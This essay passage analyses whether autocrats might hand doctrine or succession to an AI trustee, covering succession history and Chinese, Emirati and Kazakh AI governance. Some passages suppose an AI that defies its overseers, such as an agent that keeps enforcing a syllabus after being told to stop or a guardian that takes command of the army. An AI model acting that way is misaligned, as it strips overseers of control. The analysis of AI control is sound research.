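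Xi Jinping had upset this balance before he changed the rule. His anti-corruption campaign had imprisoned powerful men, including a former head of domestic security, and the party had named him its "core" in 2016. In March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, and he began a third term in 2023. Svolik's theory, which he published six years before the vote, would predict this order of events.

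An AI instructed to enforce China's 1982 constitution probably wouldn't have stopped Xi from removing the presidential term limit. The constitution let two-thirds of the National People's Congress amend it, and far more than two-thirds voted in favour. To reject the amendment, the AI would have had to judge that the delegates hadn't voted freely, and by that standard it would have had to reject most of the Congress's other votes too. Even if the limit had survived, Xi could have made an ally president and kept ruling as head of the party, a post with no formal term limit.

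### Who controls the builders

The leader is usually the person best placed to sabotage an AI guardian. In a personalist regime, he appoints the minister in charge of the project and the security officers who watch the engineers. They could build in a secret override for him, and his colleagues might not find out until he used it. Each colleague could send his own experts to inspect the code, but an expert who found the override would have to decide whether it was safer to tell the colleague who sent him or the leader. Even proposing the project could be dangerous, because the leader might see it as a plot against him.

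But the leader may have to accept such limits when he most needs help. On the eve of a battle, the ruler in Myerson's example wants 30 captains whom he can't cheat, because he would be too likely to lose with fewer. Once he is safe, he would rather have about 23. A human court has trouble holding him to the original bargain if he grows stronger in the meantime. A working AI guardian could hold him to it, which would be its main advantage over a politburo.

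Such moments come after a revolution or a coup, or when a dead ruler's colleagues divide up his powers. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that rebel leaders have to give their top commanders real control to win, and that their history together makes agreements between them credible after the war. The introduction of robot soldiers might create another such moment. If the ruler needed his generals' cooperation to bring the robots into service, they could demand a guardian in return. They would have to demand it before the robots worked, because afterwards he could manage without the generals.

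But leaders are not always weak when a regime writes its rules. Khomeini was at the height of his prestige in 1979, and the Islamic Republic's first constitution let him appoint half the Guardian Council. China's leaders in 1982, who had lived under Mao, were a better example of a group that could bargain. Yet their term limits did not cover Deng's post as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. A leadership bargaining over an AI guardian might make a similar exception for the leader's own troops, which he could then use to take control of the guardian.

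## Whether a dying ruler would appoint a machine as guardian

A ruler near death has little power left to protect, so he may accept risks that he would have refused when he was younger. He may also worry more about what his successors will do with the regime. The AI that best suits him is a trustee that obeys him while he lives and gains authority to enforce the doctrine only when he dies. Until now rulers could leave their regimes only to human heirs, who have caused them a great deal of trouble.

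### Heirs who can't afford to wait

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the crown-prince problem. Once a ruler names an heir, the heir gains from the ruler's death, and ambitious officials gather around the heir because he will soon be handing out the jobs. But if the ruler names nobody, as Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability*, his supporters can't count on anyone to reward them after he dies. They prepare for a struggle, and one of them may stage a coup early so that the others have somebody to rally to.

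The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a ruler does best to choose his son, because a son is young enough to wait. Suppose a ruler of 70 expects to live another ten years, and anyone who tries to overthrow him has a one in three chance of failing and being shot. His brother, who is 65, expects to live another fifteen years. The brother would rule for five years if he waited, but for ten on average if he attempted a coup now (two-thirds of fifteen). The ruler's son, who is 35 and expects to live another 45 years, would rule for 35 years if he waited, but only 30 on average if he attempted a coup. Brothers have been dangerous in practice. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983, and his son Bashar inherited the presidency in 2000.

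### How rulers have handled it

Most autocrats have preferred the risks of having no heir to the risks of naming one. In an honours thesis covering 1966 to 2023, Lee finds that autocracies had a formal successor only about 21 percent of the time, and a hereditary one about 3 percent.

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes what can happen to rulers who plan their succession. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan resigned in 2019 in favour of a successor he had picked, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. During protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies. An heir can also weaken a ruler without acting against him. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to leave Egypt to his son Gamal turned the elite against him before the revolution of 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert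 Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

Jason Brownlee tested Tullock's idea in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007), using data on 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs. He found 22 cases in which a son might have succeeded his father. In seven of them, the ruler had come to power before his ruling party existed. Five of those seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. Where the party was older than the ruler, sons succeeded in only three of fifteen cases. Brownlee argues that officials who had never chosen a leader through a party accepted the son because they feared a power struggle, while an established party had its own way of choosing. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that a ruler who built his own regime has the most freedom to leave it to an unusual successor. An old communist party would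 probably resist a machine guardian more than the officials of a personalist regime would, although it is also more likely to have a doctrine worth building into one.

Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states elected their kings, some passed the crown from brother to brother, and some practised primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. Subjects deposed fewer monarchs under primogeniture. Election and inheritance by brothers produced grown men who could lead an army, but by 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. The same researchers later studied 28 states over 800 years, in a paper excerpted in Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. They found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that primogeniture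 reduced this risk.

Succession rules may matter less than these results suggest. In *Time is Power*, Abramson and Velasco also use the natural deaths of European monarchs. They find that kings who had reigned longer were more often succeeded by their sons, and that their successors were deposed less often. The length of the reign affected depositions at least as much as the succession rules did. A king who reigns for a long time apparently builds up power that his heir can inherit.

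Primogeniture also took the choice of heir away from the king. He couldn't promise the throne to one courtier and then another, so everyone knew whom to follow. In 1722 Peter the Great gave Russia's tsars the right to choose their successors, but he died three years later without choosing one. If a ruler could rewrite an AI trustee's instructions until his last day, his officials would be in similar doubt about what would happen after his death.

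### What changes after the funeral

In modern autocracies, the death of a ruler is usually an anticlimax. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, looked at all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The table gives the figures from their summary in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

| | After a natural death in office | After any other exit |
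| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime still in place the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

When a ruler died in office, highly personalised regimes collapsed in 22 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for regimes with a strong party or similar institution. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute most regimes' survival to the officials the ruler leaves behind, who had chosen not to overthrow him and quickly agree on a successor to keep their comfortable positions. Comparing death with other ways of leaving office therefore makes it look less destabilising than it is, because regimes already in trouble tend to lose their rulers by other means first.

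These figures measure only whether the same group stayed in power, not what it taught. When Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan died in 2006, his regime survived easily. Schoolchildren had been studying his book of spiritual guidance, the *Ruhnama*, and applicants for driving licences had to know it, but his successor gradually dropped it from the schools. In Vietnam, the party leader Lê Duẩn died in July 1986, and a party congress adopted market reforms that December. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz would count both regimes as survivors, though a founder who cared about his doctrine might have considered them failures.

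The economist Bryan Caplan thinks such changes are the main reason totalitarian rule has been short-lived. In *What the Future Holds*, a summary of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes his general argument that foreign armies ended some totalitarian regimes and new leaders relaxed the others. On this view, succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China.

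The Soviet record mostly supports him. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death, and Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power only after three elderly leaders had died in less than two and a half years. But living rulers also changed the doctrine, as Lenin did when he brought back private trade in 1921. His successor, Stalin, abolished it again, so a succession can also make a regime harsher.

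In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, one contributor suggests that second leaders tend to be milder because a founder removes everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so only gentler men are left when he dies. North Korea might be an exception because a father can train his son to be brutal, though another contributor doubts that brutality passes so reliably down a family.

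In a rival explanation, the ruler's death matters less. The Scholar's Stage's *As the Generations Churn* argues that most people form their political outlook by about 30, and that societies change their minds mainly because younger people replace older ones. An old leader's death would then allow officials who had stopped believing years earlier to act on their views. If this is right, an AI that took over from Stalin in 1953 would have needed not only to restrain Khrushchev but also to make each new generation of officials believe in the ideology, or to govern through people who didn't.

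### A guardian with no reason to hurry

A trustee would seem to escape Herz's problem. It doesn't age, so it can wait longer than any son for the ruler to die. If it works as intended, it also accepts that he can rewrite its instructions at any time, so it gains nothing by shortening his life. It needs no followers while he lives, so ambitious officials have no reason to flatter it.

It might also keep the ruler's promises. An ageing dictator finds it hard to reward people for loyalty because they know he won't be around to pay them. He could instruct the trustee to protect their pensions, their villas and their children's jobs, and they would have less reason to transfer their loyalty to a likely successor. (He could do the same for his own family, and after what happened to Nazarbayev's relatives he might care about that more than about doctrine.)

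Caplan also argues that human heirs may lose faith in the ideology when they learn about freer countries. As long as such countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about them or fall dangerously behind. An AI could study foreign engineering without wanting to live abroad, and its keepers could reset it if its goals began to shift. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. His summary doesn't mention AI, but 80,000 Hours argues that because AI systems don't die, a regime might use them to preserve itself for millennia.

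### Switching it on

The trustee needs a signal to start. If it waits for officials to certify that the ruler is dead, they can withhold the news until they have agreed on how to divide power. Stalin had a stroke on 1 March 1953 and lived for four more days, unable to speak. His ministers met on the evening of 5 March and divided up the top posts about an hour before he died. If a trustee had been set to start at his death, a new government would already have been in place.

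He could instead have the trustee take over if he failed to confirm, say once a week, that he was still in charge. Over twenty years he would have to do this 1,040 times. If each confirmation had a one in 10,000 chance of failing through illness or a technical fault, the machine would have about a 10 percent chance of taking over while he was still in charge. Plotters could also trigger a takeover by cutting off his communications for a week.

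The system is most open to tampering when the ruler is dying. If he can amend its instructions until the end, so can a doctor, a wife or a security chief who controls access to his bedside. He can prevent this by locking the instructions while he is still healthy, but then he can't change them either, and he has made something much closer to an autonomous ideological agent than to a trustee. He also can't see the system do its job before he dies. He can order simulations, but the engineers who run them will have to live under his successor and may have reason to mislead him about the results.

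People may ignore even a ruler's genuine, unaltered instructions once he is dead and they no longer fear him. Louis XIV of France left a will that limited the power of the future regent, his nephew the Duke of Orléans, and gave a favourite son control of the young king's household troops. Louis died on 1 September 1715. The next day the high court of Paris set aside the terms that Orléans disliked, and in return he restored powers that Louis had taken from the court.

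A trustee that only issues rulings would probably fare no better than the will. The officials who survive a ruler usually unite to protect their privileges, so they would obey the machine if it helped them do that and switch it off if it didn't. To make them obey, it would need police, soldiers or robots that took its orders. The ruler would have to connect these forces to it while he was alive, so that they were ready on the day he died. A fault or a saboteur could then probably trigger it to take command of the army before his death. So the trustee's lack of power during his lifetime, which is its great advantage, would be partly nominal.

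Ministers who expected the machine to end their careers would also have good reason to remove the ruler while he was still alive to cancel its appointment. This is roughly what happened to Mugabe, whose army disliked the successor it expected. Meanwhile, the engineers in charge of the machine might attract the followers that a crown prince would have had.

### What the risk is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a ruler would need to care about the future to build a trustee. Suppose that building it adds 2 percent to his risk of losing power, and that the rest of his time in power is worth 100 to him. The expected cost is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The trustee raises the doctrine's chance of surviving him by 30 percentage points. Let that survival be worth 100 × w to him, where w is the weight he gives to events after his death. The expected gain is 0.30 × 100 × w, or 30w. He builds the trustee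 if

30w > 2,

which means that w must be above 0.067. He would have to care about the doctrine's survival about a fifteenth as much as about the rest of his own rule.

If he is old and ill, and his remaining rule is worth only 10, his expected loss falls to 0.2 and the threshold to 0.0067, or about 1 in 150. A ruler with even a slight interest in posterity would then appoint the machine. But age and illness may also change the other numbers. Rivals find it easier to move against a sick man, and the people who could neutralise the machine know they won't have to wait long for him to die.

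| Worth of his remaining rule | Added risk of losing power | Gain in the doctrine's chance of survival | w must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2% | 30 points | 0.067 |
| 10 | 2% | 30 points | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 20% | 30 points | 0.067 |
| 10 | 2% | 3 points | 0.067 |
| 10 | 20% | 3 points | 0.67 |

In the last row, he would have to value the doctrine's survival at 67, several times more than the rest of his rule, for the project to make sense. The figures are invented, but judging by them, a dying ruler's willingness seems to depend less on how much he cares about the doctrine than on whether he thinks the machine would work. The example also assumes that if he is overthrown, he loses only his remaining time in office. He has more to lose if he expects the people who overthrow him to imprison his children.

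### What dying rulers have wanted

Some rulers cared what would happen after they died. In December 1922 and January 1923, Lenin, partly paralysed by strokes, dictated letters to the next party congress. He warned that a quarrel between Stalin and Trotsky could split the party, criticised all the party's leading men, and proposed adding dozens of new members to its Central Committee. On 4 January he urged his comrades to remove Stalin as general secretary. By then the Central Committee had put Stalin in charge of keeping Lenin isolated for his health. After Lenin died in 1924, the leaders had the letters read privately to congress delegates and kept Stalin in his post. The historian Stephen Kotkin has questioned whether Lenin dictated the letters.

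Lenin worried more about the party's unity and Stalin's character than about Marxist theory. An AI built to carry out his last wishes would have enforced a rule about who could hold office, much like the guardian a ruling group might want.

Mao worried about the doctrine itself. Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin convinced him that a communist party could abandon the revolution from the top, and in 1964 his party published a list of qualities that revolutionary successors should have. This fear was one of his reasons for setting the Red Guards on his own officials. His experience with heirs fits the pattern described in Herz's article. The party constitution of 1969 named Lin Biao as his successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the government accused him of plotting to kill Mao. Mao's last choice, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and her radical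 allies within a month of his death in September 1976. By the end of 1978 Deng had become more powerful than Hua and was beginning to reform the economy.

Mao was probably the ruler most likely to have wanted a trustee. But he changed his policies so often that he might never have settled on instructions for it, and he had turned on human followers who took his earlier words too seriously.

Ruhollah Khomeini wrote a long political will in 1983 and later revised it. He urged Iranians to defend the Islamic Republic and warned them against both the United States and the Soviet Union. He expected forgeries, so he asked people to accept a statement as his only if it was in his voice, in handwriting that experts had verified, or made by him on state television. In March 1989, less than three months before he died, he forced out his designated heir, Hossein-Ali Montazeri, who had protested against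 the mass execution of prisoners. He preferred to leave the succession unsettled rather than keep an heir he thought unsound. Yet a machine enforcing fixed religious rules would have contradicted his own 1988 ruling on the powers of the state.

Other rulers did much less. Neither Stalin nor Islam Karimov, who ran Uzbekistan for a quarter of a century until he died in 2016, named a successor. Francisco Franco did plan carefully. He chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, who swore loyalty to the principles of the regime, and he told Spaniards in 1969 that he had left everything securely tied up. But three years after Franco died, Spain had a democratic constitution, with Juan Carlos's support.

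Lenin, Mao and Khomeini all led revolutions, so they are a poor guide to the ordinary autocrat, who may have no doctrine. Their motives were also mixed. When Mao thought about Khrushchev's speech, he presumably imagined what a successor might say about him. Rulers who refuse to name an heir seem to put their own safety first, which suggests a low w, but some may not trust any available heir to uphold the doctrine. Such rulers would find a machine more tempting than the 21 percent figure implies.

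Xi Jinping may be one of them. China Heritage's *You Can Get Here from There*, an interview with Kotkin, begins with Xi's 2013 question to his party about why the Soviet Union disintegrated. His answer stressed that Soviet communists had lost their convictions and repudiated Lenin and Stalin. Xi began his third term without an obvious successor.

### A son, a longer life or a copy

A ruler who wants his work to last could instead name his son as successor. This is easier to arrange than a trustee, and officials in a new regime may welcome it. But the son may not continue his father's policies. Chiang Ching-kuo, who succeeded his father Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan, ended martial law in 1987 after 38 years and let an opposition party operate.

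A selfish ruler would prefer to stay alive. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders to see how age affects their chance of losing power. In an interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he estimated that without ageing the average authoritarian leader would rule for about sixteen years instead of about twelve. As in Svolik's count, insiders usually bring a dictator down before old age does. Caplan, by contrast, has put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still rule Russia at 80 percent.

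Sandberg's figure comes from an informal model that he described in conversation, and an average can hide large differences between rulers. If 12 rulers in every 100 gained 33 years each and the other 88 gained nothing, the average gain would still be about four years. A comment on the essay *Against immortality* makes this objection, arguing that the danger lies in the few dictators who might stay in power for a thousand years, and that we can't learn much about them from past data. An end to ageing would help old, long-serving rulers most, because many of them die in office. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that among personalist leaders since the Cold War who had ruled for at least twenty years, 40 percent died in office. Among those aged 65 or over, the figure was 50 percent.

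A longer life would also make a trustee less attractive to a ruler. If his remaining time in power were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.067 to 0.67. Like a young ruler, he would then have good reason to prefer obedient guards.

He might also want an AI that imitated his judgement instead of enforcing his doctrine. Builders could train it on his speeches, letters and decisions. Forethought also considers whole-brain emulation, which doesn't exist yet. It would copy a person's mind into a computer so that later governments could ask what he thought. Such a copy could make the compromises he would have made. A copy of Khomeini might suspend the pilgrimage when the state needed it to, while a machine that followed only the religious rules would refuse. Many rulers trust their own judgement more than any text, so they would probably prefer an AI that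 imitated them to one that enforced their doctrine.

However, a good imitation would have the ruler's faults. His courtiers have spent years learning how to flatter him, and the same flattery might work on the copy. His views also changed over his life, so his heirs could argue about whether to consult a copy of him at 50 or at 80. If the copy shared his love of power, it would be a very dangerous heir, because it would have his cunning and know exactly how he had dealt with previous rivals. He would be wise to keep it switched off until he died, but that again raises the question of who would switch it on.

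### Whether AI makes dictatorships permanent

Specialists on China disagree with the more confident predictions that AI will make dictatorships permanent. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex put the question to Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, who study Chinese censorship and propaganda. He began with a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could let autocracies carry out repression without relying on people.

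Pan answered that no new technology automatically favours either governments or citizens. Social media didn't spread democracy as people had expected, but it changed how information circulates in ways nobody had foreseen. Roberts agreed that AI could make surveillance cheaper, but she described a game of cat and mouse in which people learn what the government is watching for and adapt. She also suggested that citizens could use AI to do some of the work of organisations the government has crushed, such as searching official documents for evidence of corruption. Pan added that many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so users can remove some of the political restrictions.

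Neither of them claims to know how this will turn out, and they were discussing rulers and citizens, not rulers and heirs, but their point about centralisation also matters for succession. Roberts thinks that people are coming to rely on a few large models for information, as they once relied on a few television channels, and that this makes censorship easier. Whoever inherits control of those models could use them to replace the founder's ideas, probably much faster than Khrushchev could discredit Stalin, even if the same models had helped the regime outlive its founder.

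## What autocratic governments have let AI decide so far

Autocratic governments already use a great deal of AI. How much they let it decide gives some idea of how much they would let a stronger system decide. For each case, the table gives the official position on what the system may decide, who can overrule it, and whether it follows a doctrine or somebody's orders.

| System | What it may decide | Who can overrule it | What it has to follow |
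| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots open to the Chinese public | How to answer a user | The company that runs it, and the regulator | The user's request, within limits that include official values |
| AI agents in China | Tasks within limits that people set | The user | The user's instructions and the law |
| The AI adviser to the Emirati cabinet | Nothing | Ministers can ignore it | Its brief to analyse and support decisions |
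| The AI on the board of Kazakhstan's state fund | One vote | The other directors, and the government that appoints them | Kazakh law |

### Chatbots with approved values

China has written its official ideology into its rules for AI. Under measures in force since 15 August 2023, anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service must uphold the core socialist values. The Communist Party adopted these twelve terms, which include prosperity, patriotism, freedom and democracy, in 2012. The services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

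In 2024 a standards committee under China's internet regulator turned these duties into tests. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A chatbot that always changed the subject would fail, so the regulator evidently wants chatbots that discuss the party in acceptable terms.

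Here the doctrine limits what the AI may say but doesn't give it a goal. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for a business plan. A system bound by these rules writes the most useful plan it can, leaving out anything the censors forbid. A system with the doctrine as its goal might deliberately write a bad plan to reduce the number of private shops. If the party changed its mind about shops, the rule-bound system's developer would change the tests and retrain the model.

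The party would take a risk by making the twelve values an AI's own goals. Officials now decide what "freedom" and "democracy" mean, but an AI that took the words literally could judge the party by them, as the students in the Jasic dispute judged it by Marx.

China's newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI companions, services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) lists "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past, among the forbidden content. Training data must also comply with the core socialist values.

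Most of the other provisions protect users, often from the AI's influence over them. Companies may not offer virtual partners to minors or design a companion to control anyone's psychology. If a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the companion may not keep the user talking. The fines are small, about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious or uncorrected breaches and about $15,000 to $30,000 if a breach harms someone's life or health, but the authorities can also shut a service down.

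These rules apply to services for the public, and Latham & Watkins thinks that services for internal use would probably fall outside them. The rules therefore show how the party wants companies to behave, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would allow an AI to do inside a police headquarters.

### Controllable by whom

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told its members to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also called for chips and basic software that were "autonomously controllable", which in Chinese policy mostly means not dependent on foreigners. Most of his speech was about catching up in research and putting AI to use.

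Xi didn't say who should do the controlling, but in a party regime it is understood to be the party. He seems to see AI more as an aid to the party than as a threat to it, at least online. The American translators of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) read his speech on internet governance that November the same way.

Chinese experts went into more detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two bodies under the internet regulator published it, with help from universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Loss of control comes first in its appendix on trustworthy AI, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The framework recommends a system of human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority",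 and circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to China Daily, the framework's drafters don't rule out that AI could one day become self-aware and try to escape human control.

This is official advice against building the kind of agent a doctrine would need in order to outlast its founders, but it isn't binding, and it covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

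Sheehan and Singer think the framework was mainly for readers in China, although the government published an English version alongside the Chinese one, which could suggest a diplomatic purpose. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, and standards bodies had already used the first version to plan new technical standards. Sheehan and Singer say the underlying fear is that AI might escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Because the party equates the two, it would also count an AI that defied the Politburo in the name of Marx as a failure of control.

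### Agents in Chinese offices

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as booking travel or moving files, so using one involves more delegation than using a chatbot. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that in March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw, an agent that can operate its user's computer. It adds that some employees could not install it on their own phones if they used the company's network. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026).

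The stated reason was security. An agent with access to an official's files might leak or delete them, which would worry even a government eager to delegate. The notices are therefore poor evidence that the party objects in principle to letting software make decisions.

In May, two months after the government warned its offices against using one agent, the internet regulator and two economic ministries issued national guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the guidelines as a way to promote the technology as well as regulate it. They name 19 priority uses, including the courts and e-government, according to a University of Hong Kong notice.

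The guidelines divide an AI agent's actions into three groups, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Some must stay under direct human control, others are allowed with a person's authorisation, and the agent may perform the rest autonomously. Users always keep the right to know what the agent is doing and to make the final decision.

In a ministry of education, for instance, an agent might assign exam rooms by itself and transfer teachers once an official had authorised it to, but a person would still have to approve the history syllabus. The last two permissions give the agent, at most, discretion that can be revoked. An agent that kept enforcing the syllabus after the ministry told it to stop would break the rule about the final decision.

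However, the user who has the final say may not be the ruler. If a provincial governor uses an agent to run his office, he is the user, so he has the final say rather than Beijing.

Beijing also cares who owns the companies that make agents. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that an investment security office blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal just over two weeks before the guidelines came out.

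### The Emirati cabinet's adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government* describes the system's job as supporting these councils' decisions and analysing them in real time. Middle East AI News reported that earlier trials with the cabinet had been successful.

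The system appears to have gone into service on schedule. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* (Middle East AI News, 2026) describes it as deployed on all federal boards since January of that year, and *National Artificial Intelligence System* (Abu Dhabi Media Office) refers to it in the present tense as an advisory member. Cabinet discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell how often ministers ask for its advice or what they do with it.

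Officially, the AI adviser to the Emirati cabinet decides nothing, and the cabinet itself ranks below the Supreme Council, made up of the federation's seven hereditary rulers. The announcement describes the adviser as a source of quick analysis and doesn't give it an ideology to defend. The Emirates are also a poor test of whether autocrats would delegate the pursuit of ideology to AI, because their rulers justify their power mostly by prosperity, security and tradition, and have no founding text that an AI could enforce against them.

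Other Emirati plans could transfer more real authority than the cabinet seat. The government intends to use AI agents in half of its sectors and operations within two years, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that ministers approved the first list of services to convert in May 2026. In April 2025 they had approved a system to speed up law-making by as much as 70 percent. If that means cutting the time per law by 70 percent, the same officials could handle more than three times as many laws but would have much less time to read each one. They would keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, while the drafting software would gain some of the real authority.

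The rulers have put people in charge of this expansion. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. Its members supervise the federal government's use of AI and make recommendations to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. A new authority for AI and data will also report directly to the cabinet, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*.

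### One vote in eight

Kazakhstan has given an AI system a formal vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds much of the country's oil, gas, electricity and railways for the government. The system, called SKAI, joined the board on 26 September 2025, and the fund presented it to President Tokayev a few days later. SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and other matters, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025).

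The AI system SKAI was one of Samruk-Kazyna's eight directors at the end of 2025, according to the fund's *Board of Directors*. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government is the fund's only shareholder. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for the national railway company, describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis". It also says the government can dismiss directors early, so the government can remove SKAI at any time.

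One vote in eight seldom decides anything. Suppose a proposal needs five votes, so that SKAI's vote matters only when exactly four of the other seven directors are in favour. If each of them independently backs a proposal 95 percent of the time, the chance of this is

35 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05³ ≈ 0.36 percent,

where 35 is the number of ways to choose four directors out of seven. The board considered 79 matters in 2025. At that rate, SKAI would cast a deciding vote about once every three and a half years. (If the directors made up their minds by tossing coins, it would do so 27 percent of the time.)

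SKAI's work at its first meeting was mostly clerical. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, the prime minister stressed his earlier orders to support domestic manufacturers, and SKAI then reported that the fund's purchases from them had risen by 75 percent in a year, to 721 billion tenge. It forecast that purchases would comfortably exceed the year's plan. The same account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for that year and 414 contracts with 516 producers for the year before. The earlier year would then have had fewer contracts than producers, so one of its figures is probably wrong, though it isn't clear whether SKAI or the press office made the mistake.

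SKAI was trained on all the board's papers since 2008. Officials say it follows Kazakh law, and they don't mention official ideology in describing it. An AI trained on the board's old decisions might still favour the policies behind them and keep recommending what ministers wanted in 2012. The present ministers could outvote it, retrain it or remove it from the board.

Fergana News asked whether the appointment was just a publicity stunt. The fund still listed SKAI as a director in August 2026, so the appointment has at least lasted beyond the initial news coverage. SKAI is also the name of a data platform, which may matter more than the director's vote. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* says that the platform gives the fund real-time production and financial figures from four large energy companies, including the national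 oil and gas company, and that the fund plans to connect the others during 2026. These figures make the fund less dependent on what the companies' managers choose to report. Watching subordinates in this way is the first use that Gunitsky expected autocrats to find for AI.

### Grander titles and thinner evidence

Autocracies are not the only governments to give AI systems high-ranking titles. In September 2025 Albania's elected prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, to stop corruption in government contracts. Three months later prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging tenders. Giving an AI system an official title doesn't make its builders trustworthy, and a ruler who left his doctrine to one would face the same problem.

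Examples from Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran are more scattered and can't show how far those governments have gone in letting AI make decisions. In Russia, the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party launched a chatbot in 2023 that imitates its founder, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who had died the year before. The chatbot comments on the news, but a living politician leads the party. Saudi Arabia has added AI agents to its national data platform, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, but that doesn't show that the agents are allowed to decide anything.

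Iran's clerics have the most obvious reason to want AI for doctrinal work. In 2023 the head of a technology centre in Qom, the country's main centre of religious learning, said that AI could help a senior cleric issue a religious ruling in five hours instead of fifty days, but couldn't replace the clerics. A system like this would do the reading, while the cleric would still issue the ruling and could change it the next year.

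### What happened in Xinjiang

Official texts describe who is supposed to decide, but practice can be quite different. The best-documented example is from Xinjiang, in western China, where the police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform against Uyghurs and other Muslims. This system combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to pick out people for investigation.

Journalists published some of the police's secret bulletins in 2019. One covers a week in June 2017, when the platform sent officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. Officials put 15,683 of them in camps, which the government called education and training centres, and held another 706 as criminal suspects. Two-thirds of the people the software named were in custody within days. In another bulletin, the police told officials to check each person and detain those they couldn't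 clear.

Officials kept the formal right to reject any name, but it must have been hard to use. They had thousands of cases to get through, and an officer who released somebody could expect the blame if that person later did anything wrong, so he risked much less by accepting the software's choice. A rule that gives people the final decision can still leave most of the real authority with the software if disagreeing is dangerous.

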